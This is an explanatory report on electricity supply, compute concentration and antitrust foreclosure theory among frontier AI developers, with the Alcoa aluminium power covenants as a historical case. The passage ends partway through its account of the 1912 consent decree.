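# Control of Energy Supply and Market Concentration among Frontier AI Developers

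## Electricity, data centres and the companies that train the largest AI models

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Training means adjusting a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips. Chips also run the finished model whenever somebody uses it, which the industry calls inference. The largest data centres housing these chips now draw as much electricity as a city. To supply them, a handful of very large technology companies have signed power contracts that run for 15 or 20 years, made deals with nuclear operators and acquired power plants. Economists call it foreclosure when a company denies rivals an input they need, or raises its price, so that they compete less effectively. Whether control of energy has this effect on smaller AI developers is disputed,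 as it was for aluminium smelting more than a century ago.

### Power, energy and the size of a data centre

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity; energy is the amount it uses over a period. Engineers measure the power of large installations in megawatts (MW, one million watts) and gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Equipment that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), the usual unit of sale in wholesale electricity markets. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant 1 GW load uses 8.76 million MWh a year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

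Epoch AI's rankings use IT power, which is what the computing equipment alone needs at full load. To include cooling, Epoch AI multiplies this by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Because chips stand idle and machines go down for maintenance, it puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, has about 1,037 MW of IT power, or roughly 1,240 MW with cooling. The site would use 10.9 TWh a year at full capacity, and between 6.5 and 8.7 TWh at 60–80% of capacity.

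AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report that put data centres of every kind at 4.4% of United States electricity use in 2023. The report projected that this share would rise to 6.7–12% by 2028.

### What an operator has to obtain

The operator of a large data centre has to secure four things, and a shortage of any one can delay the project.

- **Energy** is the megawatt-hours themselves.
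- **Firm capacity** is generation that the operator can count on in the hours when the whole system is under most strain. A solar farm may produce plenty of energy over a year and none on a January evening.
- **A grid connection** (in the United States, interconnection) is permission, together with the physical equipment, to draw a stated amount of power from the network.
- **A site** needs land, some means of cooling and local consent, which nobody can take for granted: Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres.

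A company may have a contract for a gigawatt of wind power but no way to draw it, because a data centre of that size must meet grid operators' special connection rules for large loads.

Data centres can get power in three ways. The simplest is grid supply, in which the local utility or a retailer arranges the generation and bills the customer. A data centre under construction in Saline Township, Michigan, will get all its power this way from the utility DTE Energy, with a battery system that the project finances.

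A company can also buy electricity through a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract for the output of a power plant, usually lasting 10 to 20 years. The buyer gets a predictable price, and the plant's owner gets an income steady enough to borrow against. The plant usually feeds the public network and may be far from the data centre, so a PPA secures energy and sometimes firm capacity but does not by itself secure a grid connection. Its effect on competition depends largely on whether it brings additional capacity, meaning generation that would not exist, or would have closed, without the contract. Examples include a new wind farm and an uprate, which increases the output of an existing nuclear reactor through better equipment. Either leaves other buyers with about as much power as before. A contract for the existing output of a plant that would have kept running anyway takes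 power that someone else could have bought.

Data centre operators can also own power plants, generate power on site, or use co-location, which means placing the data centre beside a power plant and taking power directly from it. They often do this to get power sooner. Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres for the developer OpenAI, has seven sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that at least three of them will use on-site gas plants to avoid long queues for grid connections. This probably saves time but raises the cost. Paying more for an earlier date is consistent with electricity being a fairly small part of the cost of an AI data centre.

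### Who does what

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort the companies behind AI products by role and put chipmakers, data centres and cloud services together as infrastructure providers. That heading is too broad for a question about energy. Up to four different businesses can stand behind one model:

- the model developer, which trains the model and sells access to it;
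- the cloud owner, which owns the chips and rents out their use;
- the landlord, which builds the data centre and leases it;
- the power supplier.

At Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, four layers of the project are separate. OpenAI uses the computing power, the cloud company Oracle owns the hardware, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the site, and the electricity comes partly from the grid and partly from on-site gas generation. In Milam County, also in Texas, the layers overlap. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the investment company SoftBank, is constructing the buildings and plans to build most of the power supply, while SoftBank is to own the hardware.

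As Hopkins and colleagues note, one firm can fill several roles, and the big technology companies do. Hyperscalers are companies that run cloud data centres at very large scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Google fills the most roles. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, owns data centres, rents out computing power and trains the Gemini models at Google DeepMind, and its parent company, Alphabet, has moved into power generation. SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until the rocket company SpaceX acquired it, trains models on its own hardware, has generated some of its own power and now also rents out computing capacity. Meta trains models and owns many chips but has no cloud division. Amazon and Microsoft run two of the three largest clouds, but their in-house models appear to lag well behind those of Google and Meta.

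OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly in the top layer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. CoreWeave is a specialist AI cloud, meaning that it rents out data centres filled with AI chips and is smaller than the hyperscalers. The boundaries are not always clear, because outside investors or a data centre's developer may own part of the hardware that Epoch AI attributes to a technology company, as will happen at Hyperion, a very large site that Meta is building.

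### How concentrated the field is

Computing capacity, or "compute", is the usual measure. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, rating each chip by how many basic operations per second it can perform relative to an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Ownership is already concentrated by this measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and that Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Five American companies (the four hyperscalers plus Oracle, which Epoch AI counts as a fifth) owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's estimates.

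Developers' shares of computing capacity look different when measured by use rather than ownership, because Google rents much of its capacity to others, and OpenAI, which owns very little, may have used more than any other developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the five developers Epoch believes have the most capacity, which are enough to calculate a standard measure of concentration.

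That measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. With shares in percentage points, it runs from near zero, for a market of very many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), the American competition agencies regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Treating the five developers as the whole market gives the following:

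| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| **Total** | **6,127,000** | **100** | **2,219** |

The result is well above the line for high concentration, but mostly because the market is limited to five firms. Five firms of equal size would score 2,000, the lowest possible score for a market of five. These five were also chosen partly for convenience. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that it began with the largest American developers because it knows that part of the industry best, and that the leading Chinese laboratories belong at the frontier in principle. The estimates for Google DeepMind and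 Meta are especially uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

The index is very different if the market includes all AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers hold about 38% of that total, and their squared shares add up to only about 325 points. The rest goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers and many other users, some of them large, so the true index is higher than 325 by an unknown amount. For ownership, the index is at least about 1,150 if Google owns 25% and the other four American companies own 46% between them, since an even split of that 46% gives the lowest figure. Which market matters depends on the harm in question. A small company that wants to rent chips has to deal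 with the owners, whereas a regulator worried about who builds the most capable systems will look at the developers.

The developers' share is likely to grow. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW at that point. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies together hold 20% of world capacity and grow a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Growth is unlikely to be that smooth, but the projection shows how quickly a difference in growth rates could raise their share.

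Capacity at single sites is spread more evenly among owners. These were the largest AI data centres in late November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates:

| Site | Owner of the hardware | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 |

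The five largest sites each have a different owner, and none belongs to Google, which owns more compute than any other company in the world. Together they account for a little over a quarter of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Their ranking is not stable. Colossus 2 was second on 6 November with 946 MW, but a Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW by 2028. The estimates are also rough, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, which is larger than the difference between the first and second sites.

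### Does energy cause concentration?

The companies with the most computing power are, broadly, also the ones making the largest energy deals. One explanation is that electricity has become the scarce input. A developer with money and chips but no grid connection has to wait, while a company that secured plants and sites earlier can train its next model sooner, earn more from it and buy still more electricity. The other explanation is that these companies lead because of their capital, chips and customers, and make the largest energy deals because they are rich.

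The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, made the second argument in 2025. It attributed the strength of Amazon, Microsoft and Google to their cloud businesses, financial resources and control over how AI products reach customers. These companies profit from owning a limited supply of computing if it stays scarce, and from lower costs if models become cheaper to run. Google's position supports the part of this explanation about chips, since TPUs of its own design make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

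The AI Now Institute was less accurate about the independent developers. It thought OpenAI unlikely to make much money from ChatGPT users, and saw such companies as dependent on the technology giants. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic reached that scale while renting nearly all of its computing power, much of it from competitors. This counts against a strong form of the energy explanation, but leaves open what the rent costs and whether a developer with a tenth of the revenue could get the same terms.

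If control of energy drives concentration, well-funded developers should lose ground because rivals hold the electricity they need, and the outcome should depend largely on whether those rivals resell it or keep it. If wealth and chips drive concentration, a developer with enough money should be able to reach the frontier by renting capacity, without owning generators, and limits on the richest companies' energy contracts would have little effect. Both explanations could also be true at different times. Wealth may decide who gets electricity first, and if new supply then takes years to arrive, the early buyers could keep out even well-funded newcomers.

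## How buying up an input can shut out rivals

Most purchases leave competitors free to buy elsewhere on similar terms. Early buyers of electricity can shut out later ones only if their purchases take away that option. Lawyers and economists who study antitrust (competition law) have argued since the 1950s about when purchases have this effect, which they call foreclosure. Much of the argument is about why a supplier would help one customer shut out the others, since a supplier such as a power company normally wants more customers.

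### The two-step test

Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed that courts first ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs. If it does, courts should then ask whether those higher costs enable the excluding firm to raise its own price above the competitive level. Under their test, a court should condemn the conduct only if the answer to both questions is yes.

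*Exclusion and Antitrust* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1987) illustrated the test with Alcoa, the aluminium company that allegedly paid power companies not to supply its rivals. The payments would not have harmed those rivals if they could have bought enough electricity from other suppliers, including new ones, at no extra cost. Even if the rivals' costs had risen, consumers would not have been harmed if imports, unaffected smelters or substitutes such as stainless steel had kept the price of aluminium down.

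This kind of exclusion differs from predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up, in return for uncertain profits later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs may not have to wait for its profits, because rivals with higher costs cut their output at once and the market price goes up. The rivals can stay in business throughout. The firm can also gain by preventing a price cut that an excluded rival would have made.

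A claim can fail on the second question alone, as Pepsi's did in 2000. Coca-Cola barred the distributors that delivered its fountain syrup to restaurants from carrying Pepsi, which argued that this raised its delivery costs. Jacobson (2002), in *Exclusive Dealing, "Foreclosure," and Consumer Harm*, reports that the court found no evidence of any effect on prices to customers. (Jacobson represented Coca-Cola.)

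Buying up electricity raises rivals' costs if smaller AI companies must then pay much more or wait much longer than the hyperscalers for power, or for rented computing that comes with power. The buyer is less likely to gain the ability to raise its own prices while several companies compete at the frontier, because it cannot charge more for its models if others with plenty of electricity hold their prices.

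### The Chicago objections

Chicago School scholars thought that most of the contracts courts condemned as exclusionary were efficient, and they doubted that a company could profit by paying to exclude its rivals. They argued that a chain of production yields only one monopoly profit. Customers will pay only so much for the finished product, so a firm with a monopoly at one stage gains nothing more by controlling the next. Krattenmaker and Salop reply that this argument assumes the input already has a monopoly supplier. But Alcoa dealt with several separate power companies, and a set of contracts with many suppliers can create market power that did not exist before.

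The objection about compensation is harder to answer. A supplier that turns away a customer loses revenue, and if the scheme works it may be left with a single buyer able to push its price down, so it will want payment for both. Aaron Director and Edward Levi made a similar point about customers in 1956, and Robert Bork developed it in *The Antitrust Paradox*. On this argument, a customer who agrees to buy only from a monopolist gives up the lower price a rival would have charged. Customers lose more than the monopolist gains, because they also buy less at the monopoly price and nobody gains from the lost sales. The monopolist therefore cannot afford to compensate them, and if they sign anyway the contract must have some other benefit.

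Krattenmaker and Salop answer that suppliers often need little compensation. The power companies that refused to supply other aluminium producers could still sell to steelmakers, car manufacturers and cities. Even where all the suppliers would eventually suffer, each has a reason to accept a small premium, since turning it down alone would not protect the market. Krattenmaker and Salop concede that hold-outs make total exclusion unlikely, because as fewer free suppliers remain, each can charge the excluded rivals more. Exclusion is more likely to be profitable for a firm that already has a large market share, because it earns the higher price on more sales.

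The Chicago School's remaining argument was that rivals can defend themselves by outbidding the excluder. Krattenmaker and Salop point out that a rival that must pay suppliers extra to avoid being cut off has higher costs, which is what the excluder wanted. Consumers would bear much of the harm but take no part in the bidding. The strength of this reply depends on how large the extra payment is relative to the rival's total costs, which can be calculated for AI.

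### Suppliers who sign because refusing would change nothing

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed how an excluder might avoid paying full compensation. A "naked" contract has no purpose except to exclude. The model has a monopolist, a possible entrant with the same costs, and many customers. It also has a minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a firm's average cost is lowest.

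Suppose there are 100 customers and the entrant needs 15 of them to reach that scale. Once the monopolist has 86 signatures, only 14 customers are left and the entrant stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because no rival will enter to offer a better price. A customer who expects the others to refuse should also refuse. Either outcome can be stable, although every customer would prefer that nobody signed.

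The same reasoning applies to suppliers. Suppose that ten generating companies have 300 MW each and a new AI developer needs 1,000 MW for a data centre. If an established company signs exclusive contracts with seven of them, the other three have only 900 MW, and the newcomer cannot run its data centre. Each generator would rather have two AI companies bidding for its output than one. But its own refusal makes a difference only if exactly six of the other nine have signed, because refusing then leaves four free generators with 1,200 MW. If seven or more of the others have signed, the newcomer is shut out whatever this generator does, so the generator does better to accept even a small payment. By signing eight generators, the established company can ensure that no single one could undo the exclusion by refusing.

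Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected the model in 2000. They showed that an excluder that must make everyone the same offer depends on the other side failing to coordinate, and may not succeed. An excluder that can treat people differently can succeed more reliably by compensating a few of them in full and paying the rest nothing. Jacobson gives an example from the economist David Sibley. A monopolist earns $3 from each of 15 buyers, and each buyer would save $5 if a rival entered. Compensating all 15 would cost $75 to protect $45 of profit, which is the bad bargain Director and Levi had in mind. But signing five buyers is enough to keep the rival out. That costs $25, leaving the monopolist with $20, and the other ten buyers keep paying the monopoly price.

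An excluder can spend even less by approaching customers one after another. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, the excluder needs 90 of 100 customers to sign, earns 10 from each of the 100 if it succeeds, and would have to pay 14 to compensate each one that signs. Paying 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But if 70 have already signed, the other 20 signatures would cost 280 and success would bring in 300 from the 30 customers who are still free, so the excluder would go ahead. The next ten customers can work out that if they refuse, the excluder will buy the last 20, so they may as well sign for nothing. Once everyone can see that the scheme will succeed despite individual refusals, even the first 70 will sign for nothing. This depends on the excluder being able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers, since a customer whose signature is essential could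 otherwise demand a large share of the profit.

Laboratory evidence supports part of this. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, an experiment that shares its title with the original paper, found that communication among buyers made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make them all the same offer. When buyers could communicate, sellers excluded their rivals more often if they could make different buyers different offers.

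There is much less evidence from real markets. In their reply to Segal and Whinston, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) wrote that the facts of the three Supreme Court cases most relevant to the law did not fit the theory. They concluded that the theory still needed empirical testing and could not justify a general ban on exclusive contracts.

The generator example also relies on assumptions that may not hold for electricity. The most important is that the newcomer needs at least 1,000 MW. If it could start with 300 MW, a single uncommitted generator would be enough, and Rasmusen and colleagues prove that this kind of exclusion fails where there is no minimum scale. OpenAI had only 200 MW at the end of 2023, though a company starting now would have to catch up with rivals that use far more. The newcomer might also buy power outside the region, since the location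 of training is fairly flexible, or pay someone to build a plant. But new plants take years to build, so even temporary exclusion might last long enough to matter.

### Penalties for leaving a contract

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton described a different mechanism in 1987, in which an established seller and its customer sign a contract that charges the customer a penalty for switching. A newcomer then has to undercut the established seller by enough to cover the penalty.

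Landeo and Spier (2015) based an experiment on this idea in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*. A buyer values a product at 1,600, and the established seller can make it for 1,300. A newcomer can make it for 100 with probability three quarters or for 600 with probability one quarter, but only the newcomer knows which when the contract is signed. Without a contract, the newcomer would win the sale at 1,300 and the established seller would earn nothing.

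Now suppose the contract sets a price of 1,300 and a penalty of 1,000. The buyer will switch only if the newcomer's price plus the penalty is no more than 1,300, so the newcomer can charge at most 300. A newcomer with costs of 100 can do this, and would charge 200 in the experiment, which allowed only certain prices. The buyer would pay 1,200 in total, and the established seller would collect 1,000 without making anything. A newcomer with costs of 600 has to stay out, although it could make the product for less than half the established seller's cost.

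A penalty of 500 would let both types of newcomer in, but it would earn the established seller only 500, while the higher penalty earns an average of 750 (three quarters of 1,000). The penalty therefore acts as a tax on entry, and its main purpose is to collect money from efficient newcomers. It shuts out less efficient newcomers only because the seller sets it without knowing what each newcomer can afford. If the seller knew, it would set the penalty at 500 for the less efficient type, and nobody would be kept out.

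For AI companies competing to buy power, the roles are reversed. Suppose a generator has promised its output to one developer at $60 per MWh and would owe that developer $30 for every MWh it sold to anyone else. Another developer would have to offer at least $90. If the power is worth $65 to the first developer and $80 to the second, the contract keeps it from the developer that values it more.

The theory's main weakness is that the two parties to that contract would do better to cancel it and share the gain. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, showed that renegotiation by itself removes Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result returns once the model includes investment made for the sake of the contract. In the 2015 experiment, sellers chose the lowest penalty more often when renegotiation was possible, as the theory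 predicts, but they still took some of the newcomer's profit. Even without renegotiation, most sellers set more generous terms than the theory predicts.

The motive is also weaker when there are many possible newcomers. *Efficient Exclusion* (2010) adds an entry cost to the model, so each newcomer needs some profit to make entry worthwhile. A heavy penalty then discourages the newcomers that the contracting parties hoped to collect from.

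### Outbidding a newcomer

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied a monopolist that simply buys what the newcomer needs. In their 1982 model this was a patent, but the same logic applies to a licence or a scarce site. If the newcomer wins, it earns the profit of one firm in a market of two, called a duopoly. If the monopolist wins, it keeps the monopoly profit instead of falling to a duopoly profit. The monopolist will outbid the newcomer when

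monopoly profit − duopoly profit > duopoly profit,

which is the same as saying that the monopoly profit exceeds the combined profits of the two firms. This is usually so, because two competing firms charge less than a monopolist.

The calculation changes when there are several incumbents. Rodriguez (1997), in *Auctions of Licences and Market Structure*, gives a formula for identical firms facing a simple straight-line demand curve, in which each firm's profit is proportional to 1/(m + 1)², where m is the number of firms. With the monopoly profit set at 100, the formula gives these figures for a single newcomer:

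| Incumbents | Loss to each if a newcomer enters | Combined loss | Newcomer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 8.2 |

A single incumbent loses more from entry than the newcomer gains, so it will outbid the newcomer for the licence. Two incumbents together would also lose more than the newcomer gains, but neither would lose enough on its own to outbid it. With five incumbents, each would lose little more than a third of the newcomer's gain. The incumbent that buys the licence pays its full price, while the others benefit without paying.

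Incumbents can fail to block a newcomer even when one of them could afford to do so alone, because each hopes that another will pay, as Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2004) showed in *License Auctions and Market Structure*. Suppose that two incumbents would each lose 30 if a newcomer entered, and the newcomer would gain 20. Under their formula, each incumbent bids to block the newcomer with a probability of one half, so the newcomer gets in one time in four. When the incumbents differ, the one with more to lose from entry is more inclined to leave the blocking to others, as Ju and Yoo (2021) found in *Entry Deterrence and Free Riding in License Auctions*.

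Selling more licences does not always help newcomers. If two are for sale, two incumbents can each buy one and so share the cost of exclusion without any agreement. Hoppe and colleagues point to the European auctions of third-generation mobile phone licences. The Netherlands had five incumbents and sold five licences, none to a newcomer. Germany had four incumbents and room for six firms. The incumbents there kept bidding for extra capacity after only six bidders remained, which added DM 35 billion to the total bill. They then gave up, and two newcomers got licences.

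Electricity resembles the case with many licences, because developers buy from many separate plants. In Rodriguez's model, however, a single licence lets a firm serve the whole market, so an incumbent buys another only to block entry. A data centre that needs 300 MW cannot run on 100 MW, and an AI company has ordinary reasons to want more power. The hyperscalers could therefore use up the power available in a region without any of them intending to exclude rivals.

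Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in the 1980s that a firm can also profit by deliberately overbuying an input to push up its price. Rasmusen and colleagues say this could be profitable if rivals depend more heavily on the input than the firm does, or if the firm has its own cheap supply and is less exposed to the market price. An AI company that owned power plants would fit the second description. Proving that it bought more than it needed would be difficult if its demand was growing quickly. American courts also have their own legal test for overbuying.

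Gilbert and Newbery's result assumes that whoever gets the patent keeps it, as Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. If the owner can resell it, a more efficient newcomer always wins. Google and Amazon in a sense resell power when they rent computing capacity to Anthropic. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to AI models and also competes with its customers. By giving those customers worse service, the company gains business but loses the fees of those who leave. A cloud owner deciding whether to refuse service to a rival developer would face a similar choice, and the higher the rent, the more it would lose by refusing. Besanson's model has only one supplier, however, and a developer that can choose among several clouds is harder to harm in this way.

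### Why long contracts can add supply

The case for long contracts is that many plants would not be built without them. Most of the cost of a solar farm or a nuclear reactor comes before it sells any power, and its owner cannot move it afterwards. A buyer with no commitment could wait until the plant was finished and then offer a price that barely covered its running costs. Owners who expect this will not build, and banks that expect it will either refuse to lend or charge higher interest.

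Take a plant that costs $1 billion and generates 2 million MWh a year. If its owner repays the money over 20 years at 6% interest, the repayments are about $87 million a year, or $44 per MWh. At 9% they are about $110 million, or $55 per MWh. If a contract led lenders to accept the lower rate, the electricity would be about $11 per MWh cheaper. The contract would also shift the risk of a fall in market prices from the owner to the buyer.

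Critics of exclusive contracts largely accept this. Landeo and Spier say that penalty clauses can protect investment made for one customer and reduce risk. Jacobson counts a reliable source of supply among the benefits of exclusive dealing, and notes that this was one reason the Supreme Court in 1891 upheld Pullman's exclusive contract to supply a railway with sleeping cars. But a penalty that satisfies a bank may also deter a newcomer. According to Spier and Whinston, the harmful version of the penalty survives renegotiation because of investment, so even when a contract finances a plant, its penalty may still be higher than necessary.

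To separate the cases, it helps to ask whether the contract brings additional capacity, since the 1,000 MW newcomer is then no worse off. It also helps to ask whether the contract forbids the supplier to serve competitors. Krattenmaker and Salop observe that a court can usually strike out such a clause and keep the rest of the contract, with its cost savings. A court cannot do this when a contract simply buys the whole output of an existing plant, because there is no clause to remove. Jacobson suggests asking whether the deal would be profitable even if it did not weaken any rival. It usually will be for a company that needs the power to run its own data centres.

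### What dearer electricity costs, and what delay costs

Even a successful scheme to raise the price of electricity does little harm to a rival that spends little on it. If a company uses the same amount of electricity as before, then

percentage rise in total cost = electricity's share of total cost × percentage rise in its price.

Aluminium is the classic example of a product for which electricity is a large share of the cost. A smelter uses roughly 14 MWh of electricity per tonne, or $700 worth at $50 per MWh. If its other costs come to $1,500 a tonne (a round figure for illustration), electricity makes up 32% of the total, so doubling the electricity price raises the cost of a tonne by 32%.

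A constant 1 GW load uses 8.76 million MWh a year, which costs $438 million at $50 per MWh and $876 million at $100. Doubling the price therefore adds $438 million a year, or between $263 million and $350 million if the site runs at the 60–80% of capacity that Epoch AI assumes. This increase is small compared with the cost of the chips.

OpenAI announced Stargate as 10 GW for $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Suppose $35 billion of that $50 billion goes on chips and other computing equipment that lasts five years, and $15 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 15. The annual capital cost per gigawatt is then $7 billion plus $1 billion, or $8 billion, before any interest or return to investors.

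The French competition authority gives a much higher figure, but the two can both be right because its figure is a share of operating costs, which leave out the purchase of chips and buildings. *The Autorité publishes its study on the competition issues surrounding the energy* (2025) puts electricity at 30% to 50% of a data centre's operating costs. If $438 million is 30% to 50% of operating costs, those costs come to between $876 million and $1.46 billion a year. Adding the $8 billion of capital costs gives a total of $8.9 billion to $9.5 billion, of which electricity is 4.6% to 4.9%.

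| | Smelter, per tonne | AI data centre, 1 GW for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at $50 per MWh | $700 | $438 million |
| All other costs | $1,500 | $8.4–9.0 billion |
| Electricity's share of total cost | 32% | 4.6–4.9% |
| Rise in total cost if the price doubles | 32% | 4.6–4.9% |

Halving the assumed capital cost would raise electricity's share to only 8% or 9%. The price of electricity would have to rise from $50 to between $370 and $395 per MWh to increase the AI company's costs by 32%, which is how much doubling the price increases the smelter's. The authority's figure matters more to a landlord that provides the building and power while its tenant owns the chips. That landlord's costs would rise much more steeply, although it would probably pass the increase on to the tenant.

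Delays in getting power can cost a developer far more than higher electricity prices. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of $9 billion and about 1.4 GW of capacity, or $6.4 billion per gigawatt. A developer with chips but no power would lose revenue at that rate while it waited, and would save only its operating costs. On these figures, a year's delay to 1 GW would cost the developer $5.0 billion to $5.6 billion, so a delay of about a month would cost as much as paying double for electricity all year. The developer would be better off paying up to about $570 to $630 per MWh on top of the normal $50 than leaving the chips idle for a year. This helps to explain the on-site gas plants at some Stargate sites.

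Revenue per gigawatt is an average, so the next gigawatt might earn less, particularly if the developer used it for training. The figure could also be too low, because Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026 and its capacity probably did not grow as fast.

How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on whether it has already bought its chips. If it has not, it can postpone the purchase and would lose no immediate profit, because its revenue of $6.4 billion would be less than its total annual costs of about $9 billion. It would still lose customers to rivals that opened on time, and some of those customers might not come back.

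## Alcoa and the power companies that agreed not to supply its rivals

The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only American producer of new aluminium for most of the half-century before the Second World War. Some of its electricity suppliers had promised not to supply anyone else who wanted to make the metal. Krattenmaker and Salop treat that promise as a classic example of exclusion, while other economists doubt that it mattered. Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit the United States government filed in 1937. After a trial lasting more than two years, the judge found for Alcoa in 1941. An appeal court reversed much of his decision in 1945, but on grounds that had little to do with electricity.

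### Why a smelter needs so much electricity

Refiners turn bauxite, the usual ore of aluminium, into alumina, a white powder composed of aluminium and oxygen. Smelting separates the aluminium from the oxygen. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall found a way to do this cheaply enough for industry. The smelter dissolves the alumina in molten cryolite, a mineral that is harder to break down than alumina, and passes an electric current through the bath. The oxygen escapes and the metal sinks to the bottom of the pot. The current can also keep the bath molten without another source of heat.

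The trial judge in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, Caffey (1941), put the electricity needed to make a pound of aluminium at 10 kilowatt-hours. That is about 22 MWh per tonne, compared with roughly 14 MWh in a modern smelter. Alcoa's two American smelters made just under 42 million pounds in 1912, which would have taken about 48 MW of continuous power at the judge's figure. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle can draw about 25 times as much. Water power was usually the cheapest source, so Alcoa built its first large smelters near waterfalls.

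### Patents kept rivals out until 1909

Hall's patent, which he assigned to the company that became Alcoa, expired in April 1906. Another inventor, Bradley, had patented the use of the current to heat the bath, and his patent lasted until February 1909. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeal court in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), thought Bradley's method was so much cheaper that nobody could compete without it, even after Hall's patent expired.

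The patents also removed Alcoa's one early American competitor. The Cowles companies made aluminium from 1891 to 1893, when a court ruled that they were infringing Hall's patent. They then acquired Bradley's patent and won a ruling against Alcoa in 1903. Each side could now obstruct the other, so they settled, and Alcoa took an exclusive licence to Bradley's invention. The government conceded in 1912 that Alcoa's monopoly up to February 1909 had been lawful.

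### What the power companies promised

From 1895 or earlier, Alcoa bought hydropower from several companies. According to Hand, at least three of the contracts contained exclusionary covenants, which forbade the supplier to sell or lease power to anyone else for making aluminium. Caffey found five such covenants at Niagara Falls, New York, signed between 1895 and 1905, and several at Shawinigan Falls in Canada, the earliest from 1899. One of the Niagara covenants expired in 1920, and the parties cancelled the other four in 1921. The last Canadian one ran until 1940, although Alcoa had by then transferred its Canadian business to Aluminium Limited, a separate company with many of the same shareholders.

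All five Niagara covenants were signed while the patents were still in force. A power company that signed one gave up very little at the time, because nobody else could lawfully make aluminium by the cheap process. The promises became valuable only in 1909, when the patents expired. This supports Krattenmaker and Salop's point that suppliers may need little compensation for turning rivals away.

The covenants restricted only sales of power for making aluminium. A supplier could still sell the rest of its output to a chemical works or a city, which would leave Alcoa with no more power than before. A clause meant to secure Alcoa's supply would have reserved a quantity of electricity for it, so these clauses are hard to explain except as a way of keeping out other smelters.

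### The decree of 1912

The government first sued Alcoa in May 1912, and within a month the company had consented to a court order. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, in *U. S. v. Aluminum Company of America* (1912), cancelled a series of clauses:

- A Swiss producer had agreed not to sell aluminium knowingly in the United States, and Alcoa's Canadian subsidiary had agreed to stay out of Europe.
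- General Chemical and Norton, two companies that used bauxite for other purposes, had promised not to let it go into aluminium.
- Pennsylvania Salt had promised not to make aluminium at all.
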